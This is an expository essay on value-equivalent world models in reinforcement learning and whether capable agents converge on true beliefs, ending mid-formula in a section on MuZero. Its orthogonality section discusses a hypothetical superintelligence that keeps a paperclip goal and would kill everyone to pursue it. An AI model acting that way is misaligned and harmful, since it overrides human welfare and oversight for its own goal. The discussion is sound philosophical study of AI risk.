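# Value-equivalent world models and the claim that capable agents converge on the truth

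## How planning agents use a model, and the claim that capable agents converge on the truth

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward that follows its actions. Some agents plan, which means they compare courses of action before taking any of them. To do so they use a world model, which is what an agent has learned about how its actions change its environment and what reward follows. One might expect better agents to have truer models. Some writers go further and expect a sufficiently capable agent to end up with complete and true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if there are any. Whether this convergence claim holds depends in part on what a planning agent needs its model for.

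### Planning with one kitchen knife

Theorists describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

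For example, a cook has one knife, which is sharp or blunt each week. She either uses it that week or sends it to the grinder and does without.

| The knife is | The cook | Reward that week | The knife next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| sharp | uses it | 10 | sharp or blunt, probability ½ each |
| sharp | sends it away | 0 | sharp |
| blunt | uses it | 1 | blunt |
| blunt | sends it away | 0 | sharp |

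Let the discount factor be ½, which is far too steep for a real cook but keeps the sums short.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function gives the total discounted reward expected from each state if the agent follows the policy. Suppose the cook's policy is to use the knife whatever its condition. A blunt knife brings a reward of 1 a week forever, which is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and a sharp knife is worth 14. If she instead sends the knife away whenever it is blunt, a blunt knife is worth 8 and a sharp one 16. No policy does better from either state, so this one is optimal.

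Those figures come from the Bellman operator, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It is the calculation that updates a state's value from the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state:

new v(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here a is the action the policy gives in state s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability p. Suppose both states are initially guessed to be worth 0, and the update is applied repeatedly for the policy of sharpening when blunt. The first round gives 10 for sharp and 0 for blunt, the second gives 12.5 and 5, the third gives 14.375 and 6.25, and the values approach 16 and 8. Applying the update to 16 and 8 returns the same values, since 10 + ½(½ × 16 + ½ × 8) = 16 and 0 + ½ × 16 = 8. The true value function is the only one that the operator leaves unchanged.

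So far we have assumed that the cook knows the table, but an agent in a new environment doesn't. In model-free learning, the agent learns a policy or a value function directly from the rewards it receives. In model-based learning, it estimates the table from experience and runs its updates on the estimates. The estimated table is a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment, and that an agent that aims at cumulative reward may not even need to predict its own observations accurately.

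Some mistakes in the table reduce the cook's performance much more than others. If she wrongly believes that the grinder returns knives as blunt as they left, she will never send one, and she will get 2 from a blunt knife instead of 8. Her regret, the amount by which an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable, is then 6. If she is instead wrong about how quickly a knife goes blunt, her best plan stays the same whatever probability of blunting she assigns, from 0 to 1. She misjudges the value of a sharp knife (anywhere from about 13.3 to 20, when the true value is 16) but still acts perfectly. The colour of the handle, which is not in the table, is a value-irrelevant fact, meaning that it makes no difference to the value of any policy she might follow, given her goals.

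### The argument in four steps

The case for convergence, with the practical conclusion that people usually want from it, runs as follows.

1. High capability requires accurate beliefs.
2. That accuracy extends to every matter of fact, whether or not it bears on the agent's goals.
3. If there are moral facts, they are among the facts such an agent can know. So it has accurate moral beliefs.
4. Accurate moral beliefs would move it to act on them.

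Steps 1 to 3 together imply that capable agents converge on the truth. Step 4 extends this claim from what agents believe to how they act. If step 4 also holds, an agent clever enough to be dangerous would also be good. Only step 2 justifies the inference in step 3 from what an agent can know to what it does know.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon came close to this argument in 2021. A superintelligence is usually defined as greatly outperforming humans in virtually every domain of interest, and ethics is one of those domains. So a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips should be able to work out that killing everyone to make them is wrong, and should change its goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses their example of a superintelligent Go player that understands it cannot win once someone has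 turned it off. If it can understand that, they ask, "why would the realisations of the AI stop" before it sees that reflecting on its goals is relevant? Others argue that an agent able to overpower humanity would have to know calculus, and that general reasoning that reaches mathematical truths should also reach moral ones.

Häggström's answer to the Go example distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible. An agent may be able to consider whether a proposition is true, or it may be able to conclude that it is true. Superintelligence guarantees that an agent can consider anything humans can, but not that it can reach the conclusion, since more intelligence makes a false proposition, such as that the moon is green cheese, harder to accept. Whether the Go player would conclude that killing has negative utility therefore depends on whether that is true, and if "utility" just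 means Go games won, it is false. A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, will reject that reading of the word. But even a realist needs something more than access, because an agent that is able to work out a truth may never have occasion to do so.

Others besides Müller and Cannon link intelligence to morality. Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally is "a surprisingly common one". He cites Kornai, who uses Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, and Waser, who holds that certain moralities are attractors towards which an AI would drift. As Armstrong describes them, both argue directly about conduct and don't need a premise about complete knowledge, so an objection to step 2 would not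 refute them.

### Orthogonality, and the dispute over step 4

The best-known denial of the practical conclusion is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible and implies nothing about how easy any given one would be to build.

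The knife example illustrates the thesis. If the rewards are swapped, so that a week with a blunt knife brings 10 and a week with a sharp one brings 1 (perhaps because the cook now teaches small children), the facts about how knives wear and what grinders do to them stay the same. But the same updates, run with the same skill, now produce a plan never to sharpen a blunt knife. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds that ability and goals are also independent in current practice. Engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including badly specified ones, as when a video-game agent collects points by circling for ever. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If not, great ability would indirectly restrict an agent's goals.

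Defenders of orthogonality usually dispute step 4. Dung grants that a superintelligence might answer questions about what one ought to do better than anyone else, and might write excellent ethics papers, but it need not care about the answers. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, better moral reasoning gives it no motive to change that goal. Häggström describes why the goal would tend to last. An agent considering a switch from making paperclips to preserving ecosystems needs some standard for comparing the two, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping its goal is nearly always better by that standard. The exceptions are strategic, such as when a stronger agent offers a huge number of paperclips in exchange for the switch and threatens destruction otherwise.

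This reflects a view that goes back to David Hume, that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom uses the view to support his thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. An overriding desire might defeat whatever motivation a moral belief brings, or arbitrarily high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all. The second possibility, which Bostrom covers in one sentence, would mean that the agent never reaches step 4.

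Häggström also gives an argument against his own side. If moral realism is true, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the true morality (moral cognitivism), and if whoever knows it must act on it (moral internalism), then the paperclip maker would stop making paperclips. The reasoning about lasting goals would then fail, and Häggström concedes that it was somewhat circular anyway, because it assumed that an agent can have a fixed final goal of that kind. He calls the combination of these three claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but he doesn't give it a probability of zero. The argument first appeared in his *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), which describes its own criticisms of orthogonality as "far from conclusive".

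The premises have support among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If those opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung expects realists to be more likely than other metaethicists to reject internalism.

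Dung replies that even the strongest form of internalism does not have the consequence Häggström draws from it. Internalism is a claim about which states count as moral judgements. Internalists already have to account for amoralists, who know moral theory thoroughly and give good advice but are not motivated by any of it. They accept that such people could exist but deny that they sincerely judge that they ought to do anything, because amoralists either use the words without meaning them or lack the concepts. Internalists would say the same of a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

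This seems right as a reply about danger, but it changes which step of the argument fails. If an agent can hold moral beliefs without being motivated by them, the unmoved machine has accurate moral beliefs and step 4 is false. If strong internalism is true, the machine has no genuine moral beliefs and step 3 fails. A realist can then ask how an agent with superb knowledge of everything else could miss a moral truth. The dispute about motivation doesn't answer that question, so the steps to test are 1 to 3.

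### What an agent has reason to know

Step 1 looks safe in some form, as the example of the cook who misjudged the grinder illustrates, but it is not quite a truism. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, observes that if intelligence means getting what one wants, an agent may not need true beliefs to be intelligent. It compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival and not truth, so certain false beliefs might raise the odds of surviving. The cook's harmless error about blunting is a small example of an agent not needing a true belief to get what it wants.

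Step 2 is much more open to objection, and Bostrom's own paper contains the beginning of one. He argues that most agents will want better reasoning and more information, because both help with nearly any goal, but he adds that "Not all kinds of rationality, intelligence, and knowledge need be instrumentally useful". In standard decision theory, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decisions made with it, minus the expected value of the best decisions made without it. That difference is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never affect any decision. News about the grinder is worth something to a cook who is unsure of him, but news about the colour of the handle is worth nothing, and she does better without it if learning it takes time or memory. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable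 rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain.

He notes that the formula assumes the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot read its mind. He also notes that an agent with vast ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value cognitive improvement very highly. The formula does not show that an agent seldom knows in advance which facts will matter, and so has reason to look into many that never do. These considerations widen the range of things a capable agent will want to get right, but they still support only goal-relative accuracy, meaning accuracy about matters that affect how well the agent achieves its goals, which is a good deal less than step 2 asserts.

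An agent might also learn truths it has no reason to acquire, because its way of learning does not separate useful truths from useless ones, or because, as Peter Railton has suggested, moral learning and general learning depend on each other. Nor can we infer, from the fact that idle information has zero value, how inaccurate an agent's model can be before its plans suffer. In reinforcement learning, the theory of value equivalence treats that question exactly, by specifying when a false model gives the same Bellman updates as the true environment.

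## Value equivalence: when a false model gives the right plan

Suppose an agent must choose once between a guaranteed reward of 4 and a gamble. The gamble leads to ending A or ending C with equal probability, and never to a third ending, B. The rewards are 0 for A, 5 for B and 10 for C. Nothing happens afterwards, so discounting doesn't matter. The gamble's expected reward is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, so the agent does best to gamble.

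Now suppose the agent's world model predicts that the gamble always leads to B. This is about as wrong as a model can be, since it gives probability 1 to an outcome that never happens and probability 0 to the two that do. But it still gives the gamble a value of 5, so the agent gambles, and its regret is zero.

The agreement depends on the payoffs. If B pays 0 instead of 5, the gamble is still worth 5, because it never led to B. But under the false model the gamble is now worth 0, so the agent takes the safe payment and gets 1 less on average. The table adds two more models.

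| Probabilities of A, B, C in the model | Gamble's value if they pay 0, 5, 10 | Choice | Gamble's value if they pay 0, 0, 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½, 0, ½ (the truth) | 5 | gamble | 5 | gamble |
| 0, 1, 0 | 5 | gamble | 0 | safe |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 5 | gamble | 2.5 | safe |
| 0.61, 0, 0.39 | 3.9 | safe | 3.9 | safe |

The model in the last row is almost right about the probabilities and leads to the wrong choice both times.

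### Training a model for its use

The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the model under which the observed transitions were most probable. By that standard, the model in the last row of the table is good and the one in the second row is very poor, since its likelihood drops to zero as soon as the agent sees A or C. *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski, 2017) calls this approach "an overkill" because it ignores the decision problem the model is for.

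Their alternative, value-aware model learning, is the forerunner of value equivalence. It scores a model by its error about the expected value of the next state. Take a state s, an action a, and a function v that gives every state a value. If p stands for the true probabilities and p̃ for the model's, the error is

| Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p̃(s′ | s, a)] v(s′) |

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the gamble and the model that predicts B, the sum is ½ × 0 − 1 × 5 + ½ × 10 = 0, so the model has no error at all.

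An agent that is still learning does not know the true values, so it can't plug them in for v. The 2017 method takes the worst error over a set of candidate functions. In *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), Farahmand instead used the error on the functions that planning produces. In each round of updates, the model only needs to give the right expected value for the current function, and the agent can fit a new model in the next round.

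Farahmand also shows that the error in expected value is at most √(2 × KL) times the largest absolute value that v takes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and maximum likelihood minimises it. So a model with very accurate probabilities also has accurate expected values and is safe to plan with. But a model with accurate expected values can still have inaccurate probabilities. Farahmand's extreme case is a set that contains only constant functions. If A, B and C all paid 5, for example, every possible model of the gamble would have zero error in expected value.

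The bound is also loose enough that small errors can have large consequences. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that a slightly wrong prediction can produce a very wrong value where the value function is very sensitive to small changes in the state. In the gamble, the safe payment is only 1 below the true value, so moving 11 percentage points of probability from C to A is enough to reverse the decision.

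### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea from a training loss into a relation between models. Choose a set Π of policies and a set V of functions that assign a number to every state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

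where T_π and T̃_π are the Bellman operators of the two models for policy π. In other words, if you start from any of the chosen functions and update it once under any of the chosen policies, both models give the same result. The functions in V do not have to be the true value function of anything. A rough guess from an early stage of planning will do.

In the gamble, the model that predicts B is value equivalent to the truth exactly when v(B) is halfway between v(A) and v(C). This holds if the values of A, B and C are 0, 5 and 10, but not if they are 0, 0 and 10.

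We can also hold the function at 0, 5, 10 and ask which models pass. A model that gives the endings probabilities a, b and c passes if 5b + 10c = 5. Since the probabilities sum to 1, this means that a = c. The models that pass form a line from "B for certain" (0, 1, 0), through (¼, ½, ¼), to the truth (½, 0, ½). If we add the function 0, 0, 10, a model must also satisfy 10c = 5, and only the truth passes.

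Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or functions never enlarges the class of equivalent models, and with all policies and all functions the class contains only the true model. Some additions have no effect. If the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 are already in use, adding a function that doubles them to 0, 10 and 20, or one that adds 3 to each, excludes no further models. A new function can shrink the class only if it is not a linear combination of the old functions and a constant. Constant functions exclude nothing because probabilities sum to 1 in every model. Likewise, once the set includes, for each action, a policy that always takes it, adding more policies has no effect.

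They also give a bound on how fast the class shrinks. Suppose the agent knows the rewards and has only the transitions to learn. There are |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, and none of the policies or functions is a combination of the others (for policies, not even a combination that varies from state to state). Then the number of quantities in the model that remain free is at most

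|S| (|S||A| − mk).

With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 20 state-action pairs, each with a probability for each of 10 next states, which makes 200 entries. The probabilities for each pair must sum to 1, so 180 numbers are free when there is no other constraint. If the set contains 2 policies, each function adds one equation per state for each policy, or 20 in all. Five functions therefore add 100 equations and leave at most 100 of the 200 entries free, and 10 functions leave none. This bound is slightly too high because it ignores the fact that the probabilities sum to 1. With a single policy, the bound never falls below 100 however many functions we add, because the equations for one policy constrain only one action, or one mixture of actions, in each state.

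So it takes as many independent functions as there are states, give or take one, to force the agent to the true model. Real environments have an enormous number of states, but planning need not use that many functions. An example in the paper's appendix has three states, and every arrival in state 1 brings a reward of 1. Every action from states 2 and 3 leads back to state 1, so any update gives those two states the same value. If the agent's first guess also gives them the same value, their values stay equal throughout planning. A model can then be wrong about how likely an action is to lead to state 2 and how likely to state 3, and as long as the two probabilities add up to the right total, every step of the calculation gives the same result as it would with the true model.

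### Proper value equivalence

The collapse to a single model depends on including functions that are not the value function of any policy, and it is not obvious why an agent should care about those. In the earlier gamble with payoffs 0, 5 and 10, an agent might begin planning with a bad guess that the endings are worth 0, 0 and 10. The first update then gives the gamble a value of 5 under the true model and 0 under the false one. The same round of updates corrects the values of the endings to 0, 5 and 10, because both models contain the right payoffs. The second update therefore gives the gamble a value of 5 under both models, whatever the agent guessed at the start.

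In the earlier case, the payoffs really were 0, 0 and 10, so further updates would remove a bad guess. But when the payoffs change, the true values change too, and the false model stays wrong however long the agent plans.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define a whole series of conditions of this kind, in which the models have to agree after k updates. As k grows, the starting guess matters less and less, and in the limit only true value functions are left. A model is properly value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set Π of policies, if

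ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model and v_π its value function in the environment. The set V has dropped out, so the only choice left is which policies to include. One update is enough to check whether a model qualifies. Apply the model's Bellman operator for π to the true value function v_π, and see whether it comes back unchanged. The loss that trains MuZero, a game-playing program, approximates this condition for a single policy.

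False models can satisfy this weaker condition even if Π contains every policy. A policy for the gamble is a probability q of gambling, and its value is 5q + 4(1 − q). The true model and the model that predicts B both give this value for every q, as do all the models on the line between them.

If a model is properly value equivalent for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment, so the model is good enough to plan with. To see why, suppose a policy were optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then some other policy would have a higher true value in at least one state. But the model gives both policies their true values, so the other policy would also have a higher value in the model, and the first policy would not be optimal there.

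The same proof works if Π contains only the deterministic policies, those that never choose at random. In some environments this admits more false models. Grimm and colleagues construct one where the model is wrong only about agents that switch at random between two states. But they argue that we can't safely make Π any smaller without more information about the environment. If we removed the policy "gamble" from Π, for example, a model would only have to be right about the safe payment, so a model in which the gamble always leads to A would qualify.

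A model can be useful without being value equivalent. If the endings were worth 0, 9 and 10, the model that predicts B would value the gamble at 9 instead of 5, but the agent would still correctly choose to gamble. The cook who misjudged how fast her knife went blunt was in a similar position. Value equivalence guarantees right plans, but some false models that lack it also produce them.

A properly value-equivalent model can give the right values while getting every transition wrong. Grimm and colleagues show this with an example they call the ring and the false ring. In the ring, the agent moves from state to state in a circle. In the false ring, it stays where it is. Take two states and a discount factor of ½, and suppose the agent receives a reward of 3 for leaving state 1 and 0 for leaving state 2. State 1 then has a value of 4 and state 2 a value of 2. A false ring with a reward of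 2 per step in state 1 and 1 per step in state 2 gives the same values. For state 1, for example, 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. A false model that works is easy to find here because the agent has only one action and so nothing to decide, but matching many policies at once is harder.

Grimm and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the agent had decisions to make. It moved around a grid of 104 squares, divided into four rooms, with a reward for reaching the top right corner. It could move up, down, left or right, and its actions worked as intended 80 per cent of the time. They trained 120 models from random starting points for each of several values of k, and the trained models differed more from one another when k was larger. They then picked one of the properly value-equivalent models at random and traced the routes an agent would take in it under the environment's optimal policy. The routes included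 many diagonal moves, which are impossible in the real grid, but the errors cancel out, so the values are still correct.

### Omitting, merging and misrepresenting

People often describe value-equivalent models as ignoring irrelevant detail, as Grimm and colleagues do. This description covers three different things. Suppose that every ending of the gamble also has a lamp, which is red or green at random and doesn't affect the payment. Suppose too that A is really two endings, one on the left and one on the right, which both pay 0.

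A model omits a fact if it contains nothing about that fact. For example, a model with no variable for the lamp omits the lamp's colour, but isn't wrong about it. A model merges cases if it treats different states as one. It might represent the gamble as leading to an ending that pays 0 with probability ½, which is less detailed than the truth but still true. A model represents a fact falsely if it has a definite entry for the fact and the entry is wrong, as when the gamble always leads to B in the model, or the lamp is always green.

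The distinction matters for the claim that capable agents converge on the truth, because only misrepresentation shows that a capable agent's beliefs may be untrue. Omission and merging show that those beliefs may be incomplete.

The 2021 paper's theorem about irrelevant features concerns models that misrepresent those features, although it can sound as if it were about omitting them. Suppose each state has two parts, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. Grimm and colleagues build a model that has the right rewards and the right behaviour for x, but in which y takes the same value, y₀, after every step. This model is properly value equivalent, and there is one such model for every value y could take. A properly value-equivalent model may also give y any other dynamics. Under the original definition with all functions included, the models that fix y at y₀ would fail,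 because a function that assigns 0 to states where y equals y₀ and 1 to all others would have a different expected value after a step in the model than in the environment.

Whether a feature is irrelevant always depends on the policies under consideration, Π, and not just on the rewards. If the cook from the earlier example sent her knife away whenever its handle was red, the value of her policy would depend on the colour, even though the colour affects neither the sharpness of the knife nor the reward. If Π includes policies like that, a model must also get the handle's colour right. This is not a serious problem for planning, because when a feature affects neither the rewards nor anything else that matters, some optimal policy ignores it, and the agent can restrict itself to policies that do. The lamp example avoids this complication because no decision follows the lamp.

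Bisimulation is easy to confuse with value equivalence. It groups states together if they have the same immediate rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each of the other groups. It would merge the two versions of A, but it would never replace A and C with B, because the three give different rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups have to be the true ones. Bisimulation therefore allows a model to merge states but not to misdescribe the groups. Grimm and colleagues add that bisimulation is a way of choosing how to represent states, whereas proper value equivalence applies to models once a representation is in place.

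A partial model predicts only some features of what will happen. One might predict only the colour of the lamp, and another only whether the gamble pays more than 4. A partial model is supposed to predict those features correctly, so it differs from the complete truth by leaving things out. The features need not be relevant to value, so a model that predicts only the lamp's colour would be perfectly accurate but of no use to the gambler.

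One might object that a value-equivalent model does not misrepresent anything. The agent uses the entry for B only to work out that the gamble is worth 5. Similarly, a shopkeeper who budgets for 2.4 items per customer does not believe that anyone buys 2.4 items. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a difference between fields that fits this objection. Econometricians build models to understand the world and treat a model as a set of claims that data could refute, while reinforcement learning researchers want to act in the world and treat a model as a simulator to run.

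But the shopkeeper would not expect a customer to have 2.4 items in the basket, whereas the agent acts as if it expects B. When the payoffs change to 0, 0 and 10, it reuses the same model and takes the safe payment, as someone who believed the gamble led to B would. That seems enough to call the entry a false belief, or at least something that functions as one. This reply is strongest when the model's states are the environment's own states, as they are in both papers by Grimm and colleagues. If an agent makes up its own internal states as it learns, its model may contain nothing that stands for B.

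### Permission and pressure

An agent could plan just as well with a false model, but this doesn't mean it will end up with one. If the true model is among those available to the agent, it is value equivalent for every choice of policies and functions, and it is always properly value equivalent too. A training loss based on value equivalence is therefore zero for both the true model and the model that predicts B, so it doesn't favor the false one.

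Training can produce a false model simply because its objective allows one. In the four-room experiment on the spread of models, each model was a full table with room for every true probability, and no penalty favoured simple models. The trained models still differed from one another, so they can't all have been true. Training changed each one from its random starting point only until its values were right. It didn't correct any errors that remained, but it didn't favour them either.

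An agent that lacks the capacity to represent the truth may have to choose between accurate predictions and correct values. Suppose it can store only one ending for each action, so it can't represent the gamble correctly and has to store A, B or C. Storing A or C would make its prediction right half the time, which is the best it can do, but it has to store B to get the right value, even though B never happens.

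Grimm and colleagues work through a less artificial case with three states in their 2020 paper. In state 1 the agent chooses between two actions, and the better action is the one more likely to keep it there. The model can store only one number per action, the probability of moving to state 2, and it splits the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3.

| Probability of moving to state | Action a: 1 | 2 | 3 | Action b: 1 | 2 | 3 |
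|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 exactly right for both actions, but the agent then picks b, the wrong action. Training for value equivalence brings the probability of state 1 as close to the truth as the format allows, and the agent correctly picks a. To do this, the model has to give probability 0 to an outcome that happens 40 per cent of the time and probability ½ to one that never happens. This model leads to the right action even though it is less accurate, since the errors in its probabilities for action a add up to 1.0, compared with 0.6 for maximum likelihood.

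The same paper reports tests in three larger environments: a game of catching a falling ball, a smaller version of the four rooms, and balancing a pole on a cart. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of the models, which in the first two environments meant forcing all transitions to pass through a small number of intermediate categories. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models did, and the advantage was greatest where the limits were tightest. The environments are still small, and Grimm and colleagues chose them to illustrate their own principle, but the result is what the theory predicts.

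Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, focus on agents with limited capacity. They start from posterior sampling, an established method in which the agent begins with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. In each episode, it draws one environment from the distribution, acts optimally for that environment, and updates the distribution based on what it observes. Over time, the distribution concentrates on the true environment. But identifying the true environment exactly may take far more information than the agent can collect or store. A robot in the physical world, for example, would have to learn the laws of motion almost perfectly.

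To illustrate, they describe an environment made up of N smaller ones that run side by side. Each action affects all of them at once, and the nth can pay at most 1/n per step. An agent that uses posterior sampling keeps trying to learn all N, including the ones that pay next to nothing. A sensible agent would learn the first few and stop. (How few depends on its standards, since the sum of 1/n grows slowly but without limit.)

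Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm adds a step in which the agent replaces the environment it has drawn with a compressed version, then acts optimally for that version. The compression keeps as little information as possible while holding the expected error within a tolerance D. The error is the largest squared difference between the two environments' Bellman updates over a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions. A tolerance of zero requires exact value equivalence. Shrinking either set never increases the information the agent needs and often reduces it.

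They prove that the expected total regret over K episodes of H steps each is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D.

Here R(D) is the amount of information that the compressed environment retains, and Γ is a limit on how much regret the agent incurs for each unit of information it gains. The first term bounds the regret from learning the simplified environment, and the second bounds the regret from having simplified it. A larger tolerance D reduces the first and increases the second. For example, if each episode has 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and D is 0.0001, the second term is at most 0.2 per episode, out of a possible 10. The agent may incur this regret indefinitely, since it never goes back to learn what it left out. The proof assumes that a fixed Γ exists, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave showing this to later work.

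*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) describes the result as spending the agent's capacity on the parts of the world model that it needs for planning. Because the compressed environment has the same states and actions as the original, it must still contain some rewards and transitions for the parts the agent neglects. Nothing ensures that these are correct, so in this framework an agent that runs out of capacity may end up with false entries in its model rather than gaps.

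A preference for simple models can have a similar effect. Grimm and colleagues point out that all value-equivalent models are equally good for the chosen policies and functions, so a designer can pick the one that is easiest to learn or store. Predicting B for certain is simpler than predicting an even chance of A or C. But simplicity does not always favor false models. Leaving the lamp out of the model may be simpler than including a false account of it, and one true regularity that explains the values of many different states may be simpler than a collection of falsehoods that happen to give the same numbers.

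An agent also has some reason to model more than what affects value, because it can't use value to decide what to ignore until it can estimate value fairly well. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with a method that trains predicted states to have the same values as real ones. Early in training, the value estimates were too inaccurate to rely on, so the researchers added a second loss for predicting the agent's own encoding of the next state, whatever its value.

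Whether capable agents converge on the truth depends largely on what "more capable" means. If it means having more memory and computing power in the same environment, the pressure towards false models weakens as capability grows, though the agent still has no reason to prefer a true model over a false one that gives the same plan. If more capable agents also take on larger environments, they may never have capacity to spare, so the pressure may persist. If capability means being able to pursue many different goals, the agent will eventually meet payoffs like 0, 0 and 10, for which "B for certain" gives the wrong plan. Theorems about agents with many goals show how accurate their models must be.

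## What MuZero and its successors learn in practice

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known agent that plans with a model of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level, but its programmers gave it the rules, so it could work out exactly where each move would lead. MuZero has to learn this for itself. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report that it matched AlphaZero at all three games and set a new record on 57 Atari 2600 games, a standard test for learning agents. They write that such an agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

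A model that only has to give the right values can be false in many ways and still work. But an agent trained to learn such a model might fail to, and researchers have since tested whether trained agents succeed.

### How MuZero chooses a move and learns from it

MuZero has three parts, all of them neural networks. The representation function turns the agent's recent observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. In an Atari game the input is a stack of recent screen images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also gives the example of a controller for a drone network, whose input might include positions, battery levels and lost data packets. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns an estimated value and a probability for each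 action. These probabilities are the policy prior, a first guess at which actions are worth considering. In symbols, with the raised numbers counting imagined steps:

s⁰ = h(observations); (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ); (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

To choose a move, MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of imagined action sequences. Each simulation starts from the present hidden state and works down the tree. At every point it takes the action with the highest score:

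Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after action a, P(a) is the prior probability of a, N(a) is how often the search has tried a at this point, and N is the total for all actions. The number c stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long. When the simulation reaches a point not yet in the tree, the dynamics function supplies the hidden state and the prediction function supplies its value and prior. The search then updates the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks its real move at random, favouring the moves the search tried most often.

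The prior strongly influences which actions the search tries. Suppose the search has tried action a nine times, with an average value of 0.5, and has never tried action b, whose Q counts as 0. If the prior gives a a probability of 0.9 and b 0.1, their scores are about 0.84 and 0.38, so the search tries a again. If the prior gives each a probability of 0.5, the scores are about 0.69 and 1.88, so the search tries b.

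MuZero trains on games it has already played. It takes a position from one of them, encodes it, and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions that it really took. After each step it compares three predictions with what happened in the game:

loss = Σ [ℓ_r(real reward, r) + ℓ_v(value target, v) + ℓ_p(search policy, p)]

The sum covers the starting position and the five steps, with a small added penalty for large network weights. In a board game, the value target is the final result. In an Atari game, it is the discounted reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the value after them. The prior learns to predict the search policy, which is the share of simulations that went to each action, so the next search starts from a better prior.

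MuZero's loss has no target for the next state. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state does not have to match the true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The dynamics function is deterministic, so it returns one hidden state even when several outcomes are possible. Suppose the cook from the earlier example were a MuZero agent. After a week's use, her sharp knife is either still sharp, and worth 16, or blunt, and worth 8. The model represents both cases with one hidden state, and the loss moves the value of that state towards the average, 12. No real knife is worth 12, but the model still gives the sharp knife she started with its correct value, 10 + ½ × 12 = 16.

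A hidden state in MuZero need not stand for anything, so it is harder to call false than the prediction of ending B. But researchers can still check the rewards and values that MuZero predicts, because those are about the world.

### Why the loss should lead to value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that a slightly simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on an error in proper value equivalence. They use squared errors, leave out the policy term, and treat the search's value estimates as equal to the network's. The error they want to bound is

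‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖

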